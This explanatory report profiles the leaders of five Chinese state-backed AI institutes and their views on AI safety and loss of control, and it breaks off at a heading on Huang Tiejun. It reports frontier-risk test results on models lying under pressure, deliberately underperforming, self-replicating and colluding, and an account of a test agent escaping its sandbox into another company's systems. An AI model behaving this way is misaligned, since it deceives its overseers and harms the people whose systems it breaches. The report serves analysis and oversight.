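# The heads of China's state-backed AI research institutes and what they say about AI safety

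## The five institutes and how their heads are appointed

Companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tencent build most of China's best-known AI models, but some of the country's advanced AI research happens at institutes that governments set up or fund. Five stand out: Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, Zhejiang Lab in Hangzhou and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute. Scientists run all five. Several of these scientists have spoken publicly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most intellectual tasks a person can, and about loss of control, meaning an AI system acting against its operators' wishes in ways they cannot stop or reverse.

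The *Profile* of Shanghai AI Laboratory that the Berlin think tank MERICS wrote around the end of 2024 called state-backed laboratories frontrunners in China's advanced AI development and, increasingly, in its governance. The claim about development is now dated. *The AI arms race has a new front*, a column by Bloomberg's Catherine Thorbecke (2026), listed the flagship Chinese models whose makers had recently tightened their safety work, and all of them came from companies. The claim about governance holds up better, since people at the institutes still write tests and standards for other developers' models.

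### What each institute is

The provincial government opened Zhejiang Lab, the oldest of the five institutes, in September 2017 with Zhejiang University as co-organiser. Its first director, Zhu Shiqiang, said at the opening that it was the province's largest and best-funded laboratory. By July 2023 it had 2,200 employees, and more than 90% of its researchers held a doctorate, according to Yicai Global's *China's Zhejiang Appoints Alibaba Cloud's Founder as Director*. They work on AI, machine perception, computing and networks. The lab is also putting computers in orbit as part of a "Three-Body Computing Constellation", and twelve of its satellites were launched on 14 May 2025. The present director, Wang Jian, told 环球时报 (the Global Times) that the laboratory and its partners would bring the number above 50 in 2026.

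BAAI followed in November 2018. Beijing's city government had already backed new centres for brain science and quantum information, and 环球网, the Global Times website, described BAAI as the next in that line. Peking University and Tsinghua University joined it, as did the companies Baidu, Xiaomi, ByteDance, Megvii and Meituan. Its researchers were among the first in China to build large language models. More recently they have turned to "world models", which predict how physical surroundings will change, and to simulated organisms, including a digital worm and a digital heart. Huang Tiejun, now BAAI's chair, described the worm and the heart in a talk that 环球网 covered. Good budget figures are hard to find. The entry *BAAI* in labindex, an unsigned online directory, gives 3–5 billion yuan a year (about $420–700 million). That is high for an institute whose president complains of limited resources,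 and the entry cites no source.

Peng Cheng Laboratory also dates from 2018 and is strongest in computing hardware. In June 2026 its Cloud Brain III took first place in IO500, a world ranking of supercomputer storage, according to *行进中国丨大设施“链”起产学研* (2026), an article on Shenzhen's large research facilities from 人民网, the People's Daily website. The laboratory developed the PanGu series of models with Huawei, and according to labindex, its older Cloud Brain II runs on Huawei's Ascend chips. A Shenzhen government list of postdoctoral grants, published by 科学网 as *深圳公示一批拟发放优秀博士后留深资助人员名单* (2026), lists the laboratory as "Pengcheng National Laboratory". The word "national" probably means that it has closer ties to the central government than a city institute would.

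Shanghai's acting mayor, Gong Zheng, unveiled Shanghai AI Laboratory in July 2020 at the World AI Conference (WAIC), the yearly Shanghai event where officials and institutes announce AI policy and research (He, 2020, *Shanghai launches dedicated AI lab at WAIC*). *Shanghai AI Lab launches summer recruitment for global research talent* (2025), a recruitment notice published by the Shanghai Municipal Government, lists the lab's fields as large models, robots and other "embodied" AI, AI for science, computing systems and data, and trustworthy AI. Of the five institutes, it has the most visible safety research.

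The Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute (上海期智研究院) is named after its founder, Andrew Yao (Yao Qizhi in Chinese). It is one of four institutes that Yao set up in different cities between 2018 and 2020, according to his Tsinghua University biography. Its research leaders publish on machine learning, robotics and cryptography. The city government keeps close ties with the institute. An official from Shanghai's science commission attended the opening of its new doctoral programme in September 2025, according to the institute.

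### An institute that is neither university nor company

Chinese officials call this kind of body a new-type R&D institution (新型研发机构). It is a non-profit research organisation, usually backed by a local government, with freer hiring and funding rules than a university or a state academy. BAAI is known as one, and Shanghai AI Laboratory calls itself a "national-level new-type research institute".

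The new institutes rely on universities to grant degrees. To train doctoral students, Qi Zhi's leaders partnered with Shanghai Jiao Tong University and three other universities in the city and asked the Ministry of Education for a separate quota of places. A state academy such as the Chinese Academy of Sciences answers to the central government and has a long-established system of ranks and posts, but the newer institutes can appoint an internet company's vice-president directly as head, as BAAI did.

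Unlike a company, BAAI lets a project go once it is mature enough for a business to run, according to its president, Wang Zhongyuan. In *AI浪潮录｜王仲远：功成不必在我，智源的朋友遍天下* (2026), an interview with 贝壳财经, the business desk of the Beijing News, he said that the academy takes on work universities cannot do and companies do not want to do. Its former researchers founded Zhipu and Moonshot, among other companies, and Wang said that the spin-offs bring in new research money. Huang had described the academy's role in nearly the same way a year earlier, in remarks that Peking University's Brain-inspired Lab posted as *Huang Tiejun* (2025), and called the start-ups a by-product.

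BAAI describes itself as a ["private non-profit organization"](BAAI), and labindex gives its legal form as a "private non-enterprise unit" (民办非企业单位), a Chinese registration category for non-profit service bodies. But the city of Beijing and its Haidian District support it. Funding also gives officials influence over the institutes that have more freedom. In its account of 2024, Shanghai's science commission (上海市科委) promised long-term funding to new-type institutions that take on strategic tasks. A director with such funding does not have to seek grants every year but must keep convincing the city that the work is strategic.

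### Who chooses the head

A head's title depends on the type of institution. A zhuren (主任, director) heads a laboratory, and a yuanzhang (院长, president) runs an academy or institute. A lishizhang (理事长, chair) leads the council above the president.

BAAI is the clearest example of how these institutes are governed. Wang describes its system as presidential responsibility under the leadership of a council. The president runs the academy, decides its technical direction, such as whether to prioritize world models, and answers to the council. Wang compared the early BAAI to OpenAI, which was also a non-profit at the time. He said OpenAI later went commercial, while BAAI remained a non-profit and let its projects become companies.

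Zhang Hongjiang, a computer scientist turned executive and investor, was the founding chair, and Huang, a Peking University professor, was president in the early years. Zhang was still chair in December 2023, according to SCAI's *Hongjiang ZHANG* (2023), a speaker profile from a Singapore conference on AI. Wang, who came from outside the academy, took over as president early in 2024; labindex's *Wang Zhongyuan (王仲远)* gives the month as February. Huang has since become chair, according to the newsletter Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, and now leads the council to which Wang answers.

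The government's role is clearer at Zhejiang Lab, where the provincial government itself announced on 18 July 2023 that Wang Jian, the founder of Alibaba's cloud business, would be director. He was still director in May 2026, when he spoke at a meeting in Geneva, according to the Group on Earth Observations' *2026 GEO Symposium / GEO-21 Plenary* page. Peng Cheng Laboratory's founding director, Gao Wen, still held the post in June 2026, according to the latest dated listing, Informa's *Wen Gao*, a speaker profile for a Shanghai forum that month.

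Tang Xiao'ou, a co-founder of the facial-recognition company SenseTime, was the Shanghai laboratory's founding director. He signed an agreement with the Chinese University of Hong Kong in that role in January 2021 and died in December 2023. Zhou Bowen succeeded him, but accounts differ on when. The CV on Tsinghua University's *Bowen Zhou* page lists him as director and chief scientist from 1 April 2024, whereas MERICS says he has been in charge "since July". April is the better date because the CV is the more direct record. The MERICS analysts may well have counted from July 2024 because Zhou gave what MERICS calls his inaugural speech at WAIC that month. Every start date on the CV falls on the first of a month, so the exact day means little. Neither account identifies who chose him.

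| Institute | Head | Dates in post | Earlier career | Route into the post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Tang Xiao'ou, director | In post by January 2021; died December 2023 | Co-founder of SenseTime | Founding director |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Zhou Bowen, director and chief scientist | Since April 2024 | IBM, 2003–2017; JD.com, 2017–2021; founder of the start-up Frontis; Tsinghua professor | Succeeded Tang |
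| BAAI | Zhang Hongjiang, chair | From 2018; still listed December 2023 | Microsoft; chief executive of Kingsoft; venture investor | Founding chair |
| BAAI | Huang Tiejun, president, then chair | President until early 2024; chair since | Peking University professor | Moved from president to chair |
| BAAI | Wang Zhongyuan, president | Since early 2024 | Microsoft Research Asia; Facebook; Meituan; Kuaishou | Came from an internet company |
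| Peng Cheng Laboratory | Gao Wen, director | Since the founding; listed June 2026 | Peking University professor; vice-president of the national science foundation | Founding director |
| Zhejiang Lab | Zhu Shiqiang, director | 2017–2023 | Zhejiang University professor | First director |
| Zhejiang Lab | Wang Jian, director | Since July 2023; listed May 2026 | Microsoft Research Asia; founder of Alibaba Cloud | Provincial government named him |
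| Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute | Andrew Yao, president | Since the founding; listed October 2025 | Princeton until 2004, then Tsinghua; Turing Award, 2000 | Founder |

The three most recent outside appointments, in Hangzhou, Beijing and Shanghai, all went to men who had held senior jobs at big internet companies. The two institutes that still have their founding heads, Peng Cheng and Qi Zhi, are led by career academics. Zhang helped to found Microsoft's Beijing research laboratory, Wang Zhongyuan spent more than six years there and Wang Jian was one of its executives. These three know the Western field first-hand and have very likely come across its arguments about AI risk.

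The institute heads often hold public office too, though it is hard to say how far this is because of their jobs. Gao is a deputy to the National People's Congress, China's legislature. He also served three terms on the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, the state's main advisory body, ending in 2018, so he had political standing before his laboratory existed. Zhou is vice-chair of the industry ministry's committee on AI standards and a member of an education ministry committee. None of these biographies lists a Communist Party post, but this is little guide to the Party's influence, since Chinese public institutions normally have a Party secretary working alongside the head.

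### The official position on loss of control

How much a director's statement about AI risk means depends on what the government has already said. The government's main policy document on the subject is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which has gone through three versions. The Chinese word translated as "Safety" in the title, anquan (安全), means both "safety" and "security", and officials use it in both senses. A call to strengthen AI anquan may therefore be about AI escaping human control, or about hackers and foreign software.

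The first version came out in September 2024 under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. It said that one cannot rule out a future AI that acquires outside resources on its own, copies itself, becomes self-aware and seeks power, and so competes with humans for control. The Straits Times, in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), traced how the wording then became stronger. The September 2025 version added a sudden "leap" in intelligence before the AI acquires resources, and a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". An expert commentary on the regulator's website explained the principle as a guard against dangers to human survival.

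Version 3.0 followed in September 2026. Thorbecke writes that it "explicitly adds loss of control risks". The drafters had already included these risks two years earlier, so they probably gave them a fuller treatment or their own heading.

By then China's leader, Xi Jinping, had taken up the theme, telling WAIC in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control". The Chinese account of his talks with Donald Trump at the APEC summit in Shenzhen later that year included almost the same phrase. Regulators had also begun to turn the idea into instructions. Under guidelines from May 2026, developers of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions.

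None of this means that Beijing wants to slow down. Thorbecke notes that Chinese officials publicly dismiss existential threats as American fearmongering, and the Global Times, a state newspaper, attacked the American company Anthropic's calls for a slower pace as a "Cold War" tactic. These statements are hard to reconcile with a commentary about human survival on the regulator's own website. Most likely, Beijing takes the need to control AI seriously but has not decided how seriously to take the risk of extinction, or at least does not want to discuss it in terms that Americans chose.

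### How freely a director can speak

According to Logogram, prominent people in China generally do not voice beliefs that conflict with Party guidelines, and some pass on messages they have been told to promote. Where the leadership has not settled on a position, experts have considerable room to speak about their own fields, so what they choose to say is some evidence of what they think.

The date of a statement therefore matters a great deal. A director who says in late 2026 that humans must keep control of AI is repeating Xi, so the statement is almost no evidence of what the director believes. The same statement was stronger evidence in 2021, when there was no framework to repeat. The best evidence comes from statements that go beyond the official line, such as support for a pause in development or a complaint that Chinese laboratories spend too little on safety.

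Some in Washington doubt that Chinese statements about AI safety mean anything. Thomas Mahnken of CSBA, a defence think tank, told a congressional hearing in June 2025 that he suspected there was "no parallel conversation going on in the PRC" about the risks. Others accept that Chinese scientists talk about danger but think they do so to reassure Western governments, and perhaps to encourage them to slow down, while Chinese developers carry on as before. Some of the directors' statements fit this suspicion. Zhou made his first speech as director at WAIC, which has an international audience, and called safety a global public good. Some directors have also signed joint statements with Western scientists, which are meant to reach foreign readers.

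Logogram replies that most of the remarks it collected from Huang, Zhou and the Tsinghua scientist Zhang Bo are in Chinese, on Chinese platforms, and that many come from speeches to Chinese audiences that nobody promoted abroad. That makes them an unlikely way to fool foreigners. So far they have mainly affected Chinese readers, for whom these men are some of the most authoritative voices on what AI may do to society.

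That is good evidence against the claim that the talk is meant for foreign audiences. It is weaker evidence that the speakers mean what they say, because a scientist can perform for a home audience too. Logogram says some experts may speak up mainly to be seen among the world's far-sighted technologists, and that this is more likely the more recent and limited their involvement. It also focuses on three of the most outspoken scientists in the country, so its evidence doesn't show how common such worries are among their colleagues.

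People who run institutions rarely speak only for themselves. In a November 2026 interview, a reporter asked Wang Zhongyuan whether his concern about the safety of robots was his personal judgment or the academy's duty. Wang answered, in the language of an official speech, that it was the academy's "historical responsibility" and mission. But he also said that BAAI planned to release test data and standards for the safety of physical AI the following month, and outsiders can check whether it does.

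## Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory: safety and capability at the same pace

Zhou Bowen's signature principle is that AI safety and capability should advance at the same rate, which he calls the AI-45° Law. His laboratory has since built risk tests and trained a model based on it.

### The line and its angle

Zhou and three colleagues set out the principle in December 2024 in *Towards AI-45° Law* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2024). They begin by criticising developers for building a model first and dealing with its weaknesses afterwards, with fixes that each cover only one kind of system or attack. Red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults, misses many of them. Users can tamper with the watermarks that identify AI-made content, and guardrails often make a model less useful. The paper calls the resulting systems, which are powerful but fragile, "crippled AI".

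The law is drawn as a graph with capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical one, so a developer who improves both at the same rate moves along a 45° diagonal. Below the diagonal, capability is ahead of safety, and Yang and colleagues think AI development is now far below it. The lower right corner holds the red lines, which are things AI systems should never do, whatever the benefit. These are copying or improving themselves, seeking power, helping people make weapons, carrying out cyberattacks and deceiving. The list comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), meetings at which Chinese and Western scientists sign joint statements. A yellow line gives early warning. Models that have not reached it need only basic tests, and models beyond it need stricter ones.

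"Law" is a strong word for this recommendation, since Yang and colleagues don't require strict adherence. They allow "some flexibility" within a range but never say how wide it is. *R2AI*, a later paper Zhou co-wrote (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025), calls temporary departures from the line tolerable, also without saying how large they can be. According to the paper, staying below the line raises the risk of catastrophe, while rising above it may hold back innovation unnecessarily. Zhou therefore counts too much safety as a mistake too, though someone concerned only with catastrophe would see no harm in it.

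The 45° angle is harder to defend because it depends on how each scale is set. A model's angle on the chart is the arctangent of its safety score divided by its capability score. A hypothetical model that scores 80 for capability and 50 for safety has an angle of 32°, well below the 45° line. If the safety scale were doubled so that the same answers earned 100 points, the angle would be 51° and the same model would be above the line. The 45° line is therefore meaningless until someone fixes both scales and explains why a point of safety should equal a point of capability. Comparing percentage growth would remove the units, but the result would then depend on where each scale has its zero.

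Yang and colleagues give no units for either axis. Sun and colleagues use scores from the benchmark site aiben.ch, and their chart shows leading models such as GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 scoring much higher on capability than on safety. But the two scores come from different tests, so an easier set of safety questions would move every model closer to the line.

A weaker version of the claim still holds, and it doesn't require measuring safety and capability on the same scale. If new models are more capable than old ones but do worse on the same safety tests, safety is falling behind.

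### The Causal Ladder

Yang and colleagues also propose a plan for staying near the line, called the Causal Ladder of Trustworthy AGI. They borrow its structure from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who sorts causal questions into three rungs: which things occur together, what happens if someone intervenes, and what would have happened if something had been different.

The lowest layer is approximate alignment, where training data brings a model roughly into line with human values. The paper lists supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on good sample answers, and machine unlearning, which removes the influence of particular data such as private information. In the middle, "intervenable" layer, people can check and correct a model's reasoning. This layer includes learning from human or AI feedback, adversarial training, control over the style and content of a model's output, and mechanistic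 interpretability, in which researchers change a model's internal features and observe the effects. In the top, "reflectable" layer, the model examines its own decisions. The methods in this layer are value reflection, world models that predict the effects of an action, and counterfactual interpretability, which traces what caused an output.

Alongside the layers are five levels of trustworthiness:

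1. Perception: the system gathers and interprets information reliably.
2. Reasoning: people can follow and verify its steps.
3. Decision-making: its choices, especially in robots, are timely, explainable and in line with human values.
4. Autonomy: it regulates and corrects itself when it works alone.
5. Collaboration: it works safely with people and with other AI systems.

The higher levels depend more on the reflectable layer. In 2024 Yang and colleagues placed Llama, Qwen and the laboratory's own InternLM at the first level, and OpenAI's o1-preview at the second. AI agents now work alone and in groups, so their users already need the fourth and fifth levels, even if no one knows how to provide them.

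The sorting of techniques into layers looks doubtful. Unlearning is a deliberate change to a model, which sounds like an intervention, yet it sits in the layer for mere association. Zhou's group has also changed where it puts reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way of making chatbots behave. The 2024 paper has it in the middle layer, but less than nine months later Sun and colleagues put it in the bottom one, next to supervised fine-tuning. The analogy with Pearl can't add much if the field's main alignment technique can change layers so easily.

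The paper lists some research goals as if they were tools. "Value reflection" describes what a safe AI would do but gives an engineer little idea of how to build one. Scalable oversight, the supervision of systems too capable for people to check unaided, is an open problem. The 45° diagram also resembles an earlier graph by METR, an American group that tests AI models, but this is a smaller complaint because Yang and colleagues openly present the yellow line as an extension of existing schemes such as Anthropic's responsible scaling policy.

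### Testing other developers' models

In 2025 the laboratory turned the coloured lines into a procedure, the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which it wrote with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. Assessors describe each danger by where the model operates, who or what poses the threat, and which of the model's abilities makes the harm possible. They then place the model in a green, yellow or red zone. Developers can release green-zone models routinely with monitoring, while yellow-zone models need stronger safeguards and a controlled release. For red-zone models, developers have to suspend development, deployment or both until the risk is under control.

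The red-zone rule is the closest the laboratory comes to supporting a pause, and it goes further than the government's general statements about keeping AI under control. So far it has not restricted anyone. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covered 18 models and found none in the red zone.

| Risk area | What the testers looked for | Result, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
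| Cyber offence | Breaking into servers in hacking contests; turning a vulnerability into a working attack | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Biological and chemical risks | Fixing faulty laboratory protocols; hazardous knowledge; failure to refuse dangerous requests | Testers could not rule out yellow for most models |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Shifting the opinions of people or other models through dialogue | Most models yellow |
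| Strategic deception and scheming | Lying under pressure; deliberately underperforming in tests | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Uncontrolled AI research and development | Appearing to pursue the set goal while secretly pursuing another | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Self-replication | Copying itself to other machines without supervision | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
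| Collusion | Several agents working together on fraud | No zone given |

The models ranged from 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. Thirteen were open models from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta and Mistral, and five were closed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The selection probably makes the results look milder, because several of the closed models were cheaper versions, such as o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, rather than their makers' strongest. The laboratory also left out its own InternLM models. Including them would have shown good faith, since the laboratory chose the thresholds and ran the tests itself.

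Newly released models had gradually declining safety scores in cyber offence, persuasion and collusion. This supports the weaker form of the 45° claim, regardless of how many points of safety equal a point of capability.

Shanghai AI Lab continued the project with version 1.5 of its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, released in February 2026. The report included harder cyberattack scenarios and tests of whether newly released models can persuade other models. It also examined "mis-evolution", in which an agent goes wrong as it adds to its own memory and tools, and tested ways to reduce the risks. It covered five areas, dropping collusion as well as biological and chemical risks, where the first report had been least reassuring.

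The clean result of July 2025 is now a historical baseline and can't be used to describe current models. In August 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* reported that the risk indices on Concordia's separate monitoring platform had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. The platform has its own measures, so this doesn't mean that those models would land in the laboratory's red zone.

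Concordia has also done this kind of work with a company. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) has contributors from Concordia and the model developer Z.AI. A company that releases its own models can act on a framework in ways an outside tester cannot.

### Training a model to follow the law

The laboratory built SafeWork-R1, a model that reasons about images as well as text, to try to show that the law works in practice. Its training method, SafeLadder, uses reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, automatic verifiers score them against several principles, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The training has several stages and is meant to improve safety and general reasoning together. When the model is in use, it can search and reflect before it answers, a second model can steer it towards preferred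 values, and users can edit its chain of reasoning to correct it.

*SafeWork-R1* (2025) presents its results as proof that safety and capability can rise together, contrary to the common view that one comes at the other's expense. The finding is useful if it holds up across many kinds of test. But it doesn't show that the two rise at the same pace, as the 45° line requires, because a model can improve on both at different rates.

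A stronger objection is that the method differs little from ordinary training. Reinforcement learning with automatic scoring is standard for reasoning models, and most large developers include safety among the things they score. SafeLadder is also a form of post-training, applied to a model that has already learned most of what it knows. Sun and colleagues criticise fine-tuning after development as "Make AI Safe" and want researchers to "Make Safe AI" instead, with safety in the design from the start. SafeWork-R1 combines safety and capability earlier and more thoroughly than a filter added before release would, but it seems closer to the practice Zhou criticises than to the one he recommends.

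He recommends a more ambitious approach, which Sun and colleagues compare to an immune system that grows stronger through contact with disease. Developers first verify that a system is within a safety margin, then put every upgrade through simulated attacks and corrections that keep it there, and repeat. If the system shows red-line behaviour, they halt it, redraw the margin and rebuild from a checkpoint they can verify. The paper also extends the Causal Ladder to five levels: alignment, intervention, imitation of safe reasoning, safety mechanisms that adapt by themselves, and finally mathematical proof.

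The argument works like a proof by induction, so it needs a sound starting point and a reliable step. Nobody can yet verify a large model in the sense required. Small chances of failure at each step also add up. If each upgrade had an independent 99% chance of staying within the margin (an invented figure), the chance that fifty in a row would do so is only about 60%. The halt-and-rebuild rule helps when developers notice a failure, but a deceptive system might hide it.

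In the same paper, Sun and colleagues take a position on loss of control that many safety researchers would find alarming: AI should form its own goals, under continual safety supervision. They accept that danger is greatest when a system combines intelligence, the ability to act and goals of its own. But they reject building AI only as a tool, because having its own goals could keep its behaviour consistent in unfamiliar situations. They admit that their approach creates a critical vulnerability. Zhou's concern about advanced AI is plainly compatible with building very autonomous systems.

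### What Zhou said in 2026

In June 2026 Zhou argued in *China Cyberspace*, the internet regulator's official magazine, that the country must stop treating AI safety as an afterthought, according to Trivium China's *Policy advisor criticizes AI safety practices* (2026). He objected that companies build models first and add guardrails later. Criticizing companies in an official magazine carries fairly little risk, but Zhou had put his name to nearly the same criticism in December 2024, and that consistency is better evidence of conviction than any single speech.

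He spoke again on 17 July, at the close of WAIC's main forum. According to 界面新闻 (Jiemian News), he said that AI can act on people's behalf but cannot take responsibility for them, and that people should never hand over authority faster than they can verify AI. This broadly echoes Xi's speech at the same conference, but the condition about verification is more specific. Following it would require companies to stop giving agents new powers whenever testing fell behind, even if customers wanted them. Zhou didn't say who would decide whether testing had fallen behind.

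Two days later Fan Jialai and Jiang Haixiao of 澎湃新闻 (The Paper) published an interview in which he said people used to think of development and safety as a tug-of-war, but he now preferred to compare them to climbing a mountain. He said every step up needs safe footing, and a climber must not ignore danger to reach the top or stand still for the sake of safety. This comparison makes the same point as the 45° line and avoids the problem of units. It also leaves out the case that worries advocates of a pause, where the climber can't tell whether the next foothold will hold.

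In the interview Zhou separated the risks of AI as a tool from its risks as a "cognitive subject", something that thinks for itself. Hacking is a risk of the first kind, though the same skills can repair software automatically. He illustrated the second kind with a tiger cub, which looks sweet when small but may turn on people once it has grown, and gave no date or probability for this. He then cited the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's admission that he had been wrong to predict, about a decade ago, that radiologists would be out of work within five years. Zhou said Hinton had overestimated the speed of the technology and underestimated how closely it is tied to social institutions. He said society needs governance because even leading experts misjudge such things.

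He also praised Beijing for its long-standing policy of "coordinating development and security", and contrasted it with the swings between America's two parties and the disagreements within Europe. An official could have said the same. His image of the mountain fits the official slogan well, but his image of the tiger does so less because it presents AI itself as a possible danger, not only the people who misuse it.

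### The national standards group

Zhou now has a more direct way to influence developers. On 20 March 2026 TC260, the national committee that writes China's cybersecurity and AI safety standards, announced an AI safety working group, WG9, with him as chair. Most of this work had previously been handled by a group that also covered quantum computing and other new technologies. According to AI Safety in China, WG9's four vice-chairs come from the national cybersecurity emergency team, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center and CAICT, a think tank under the industry ministry. With so many security officials in the group, anquan could easily come to mean protection from hackers more than control over AI.

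WG9 is to propose a structured system of AI safety standards. TC260 had published a first version in January 2025 to put the government's 2024 safety framework into practice, and it had not updated the system when the framework changed that September. At the group's first meeting, on 31 March, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". The priorities that TC260 published four days later were more immediate:

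- security grades for AI applications
- assessments of how mature an organisation's AI security is
- services in which AI imitates a person
- agent safety
- guardrails
- data security and personal information

None of them names deception or self-replication, which Zhou's laboratory has been testing for since 2025.

His concerns and the committee's overlap most on agents. TC260 followed with a 90-page report that identified 11 threats from autonomous agents and proposed eight standards, six of them for the next year or two, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. Most of the threats are practical, such as data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread from one system to another. But the report also recommends limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene, which would matter for loss of control too.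 Concordia AI credits both the agent report and version 3.0 of the government's safety framework to TC260, and it is unclear how much of either came from Zhou's group. Concordia is a member of WG9 and co-wrote the laboratory's framework, so its accounts are well informed but not independent.

Zhou also wants the standards to work across borders. At the March meeting he suggested that countries explore recognising each other's evaluation results. In August he told TIME (*Zhou Bowen*, 2026) that China and the United States don't need identical governance systems as long as they share testing methods and promptly report incidents to each other. "Safety is not a brake on AI innovation," he said, calling it part of the infrastructure that lets new technology move beyond the demonstration stage. Sharing testing methods is easier than sharing incident reports, since his laboratory already tests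 Chinese and Western models with the same tools. Incident reports would require developers to disclose failures under their own names, and CAICT, whose Wei Kai is one of Zhou's vice-chairs, has so far published its safety results with the names removed.

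## The Beijing Academy's three leaders: Zhang Hongjiang, Huang Tiejun and Wang Zhongyuan

The red lines in Zhou's diagram come from a statement that Chinese and Western scientists signed in Beijing in March 2024. The three men who have led the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) all signed it but have since said quite different things about AI. Zhang Hongjiang, the founding chair, thinks AI has already crossed some of the lines. Huang Tiejun, the current chair, doubts that people can control AI at all, and Wang Zhongyuan, the president, talks mostly about robots.

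### What the scientists signed in Beijing

IDAIS began in October 2023 with a meeting near Oxford, convened by the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University. The Safe AI Forum, which takes no money from AI companies, supports the series. Later meetings took place in Beijing and Venice in 2024, Shanghai in 2025 and London in April 2026, and each produced a joint statement. Zhang Hongjiang signed the first three, Wang signed the Beijing and Venice statements, and Huang signed the Beijing one.

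IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives five lines:

- **Replication and improvement:** no system should be able to copy or improve itself unless people explicitly approve and help.
- **Power:** no system should act to gain undue power or influence.
- **Weapons:** no system should make it much easier to design weapons of mass destruction, or break the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
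- **Cyberattacks:** no system should be able to carry out attacks on its own that cause serious financial loss or similar harm.
- **Deception:** no system should be able to keep misleading its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other lines.

The signatories wanted governments to register AI models and training runs above a certain size, and developers to show convincingly that their models would not cross the lines. They also asked developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and two people from Chinese companies that build large models, the chief executive of Zhipu and the head of research at ByteDance.

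On the second day the scientists took the proposal to senior Chinese officials and company heads. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, published by FAR.AI, a safety research group whose founder also signed, reports that the officials "expressed enthusiasm", which did not commit them to anything.

By the London meeting the scientists were more worried about the near future. In their statement, reproduced in full in 清华大学智能产业研究院's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026), they predicted that groups with very few resources would gain some state-level cyberattack abilities within a year. They listed loss of control among the broader risks still ahead. They wanted legally binding thresholds at which developers would have to test a model and delay its release. They thought delay was especially important for open-weight models, which cannot be recalled once they are available for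 anyone to download.

### Zhang Hongjiang: some lines already crossed

In July 2026 an AI agent that OpenAI was testing broke out of its closed test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open models. Zhang discussed the incident in Singapore on 24 September, in an interview for 第一财经's *专访张宏江* (2026). He said he feared that AI had crossed some of the red lines.

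He didn't specify which ones. The obvious candidate is the line on cyberattacks that cause serious losses. Zhang said the amount of harm was not what made the event important, but the line covers what a system is able to do. An agent that can break into a large software platform during a test could probably do serious damage elsewhere, so on that reading he is right. The escape may also count as seeking undue power, since the agent gained access that nobody had given it. Nothing in the account suggests that it copied itself or helped anyone make a weapon.

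Zhang was troubled that nobody had designed the model to do harm. He divides the risks of large models into three kinds: criminals may misuse a model, its designers may build it with malicious intent, or a model built with good intentions may cause unexpected damage while carrying out a task. He finds the third kind the most frightening because the model "has the ability to design its own behaviors without realizing the risks involved", as translated in Yicai Global's *Far Greater Priority Should be Given to AI Security, Insider Says* (2026). Unexpected damage is also hard to guard against, because a company can screen its customers for criminals but can't tell in advance which ordinary tasks from honest customers will cause harm.

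Zhang also said that open-weight models carry a higher risk of misuse than closed ones because they are easy to retrain. This is awkward for BAAI, which publishes models openly.

Zhang's main complaint is that spending on AI safety research is far from enough. He recalled that a Berkeley professor at the first IDAIS meeting asked what share of research spending on nuclear power stations goes to safety. The reporter guessed 95%. Zhang gave no figure for nuclear power or AI, but said that a nuclear plant must not fail, because the one accident at Chernobyl caused decades of damage. He wanted more effort shifted from extending models' abilities to testing their reliability.

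The comparison is a useful reminder of priorities but a poor guide to a budget. Engineers already know how to make a reactor produce electricity, so much of the remaining research naturally concerns safety, whereas AI developers are still finding out what their systems can do. The one-third share that Zhang agreed to in Beijing is a more useful target because someone can check a laboratory's accounts against it.

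Zhang thinks AI is harder to police than nuclear technology. Satellites and earthquake sensors can detect nuclear sites and tests, while a model is software and leaves fewer traces. A few state bodies carry out nuclear tests, but frontier models are built by many companies that compete for profit. He may be too pessimistic about detection, since training the largest models takes enormous data centres that are hard to hide. Competition is the bigger obstacle. He said the world can't rely on individual countries or companies to restrain themselves, and he wants countries to coordinate and supervise development across borders.

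He accepts that if one country stops, another will catch up, but he said, "National interests must yield in the face of risks to humanity's future survival". He presented this as his own opinion, not the official line, and called zero-sum thinking about AI short-sighted. He was speaking in Singapore, which fits the suspicion that such talk is meant for foreigners, but 第一财经 printed the remark in bold for its Chinese readers.

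Zhang, now an investment partner at the Chinese venture capital firm Source Code Capital, can also speak more freely than a serving director. In the same interview he denied that there was a bubble in AI infrastructure, and said that data-centre investment took up no larger a share of GDP than railway building had in the nineteenth century. He didn't call for a pause. His warning that safety is underfunded is more credible than his defence of the building boom, because a technology investor has an interest in defending the boom and much less to gain from the warning.

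### Huang Tiejun: from the "superbrain" to coexistence

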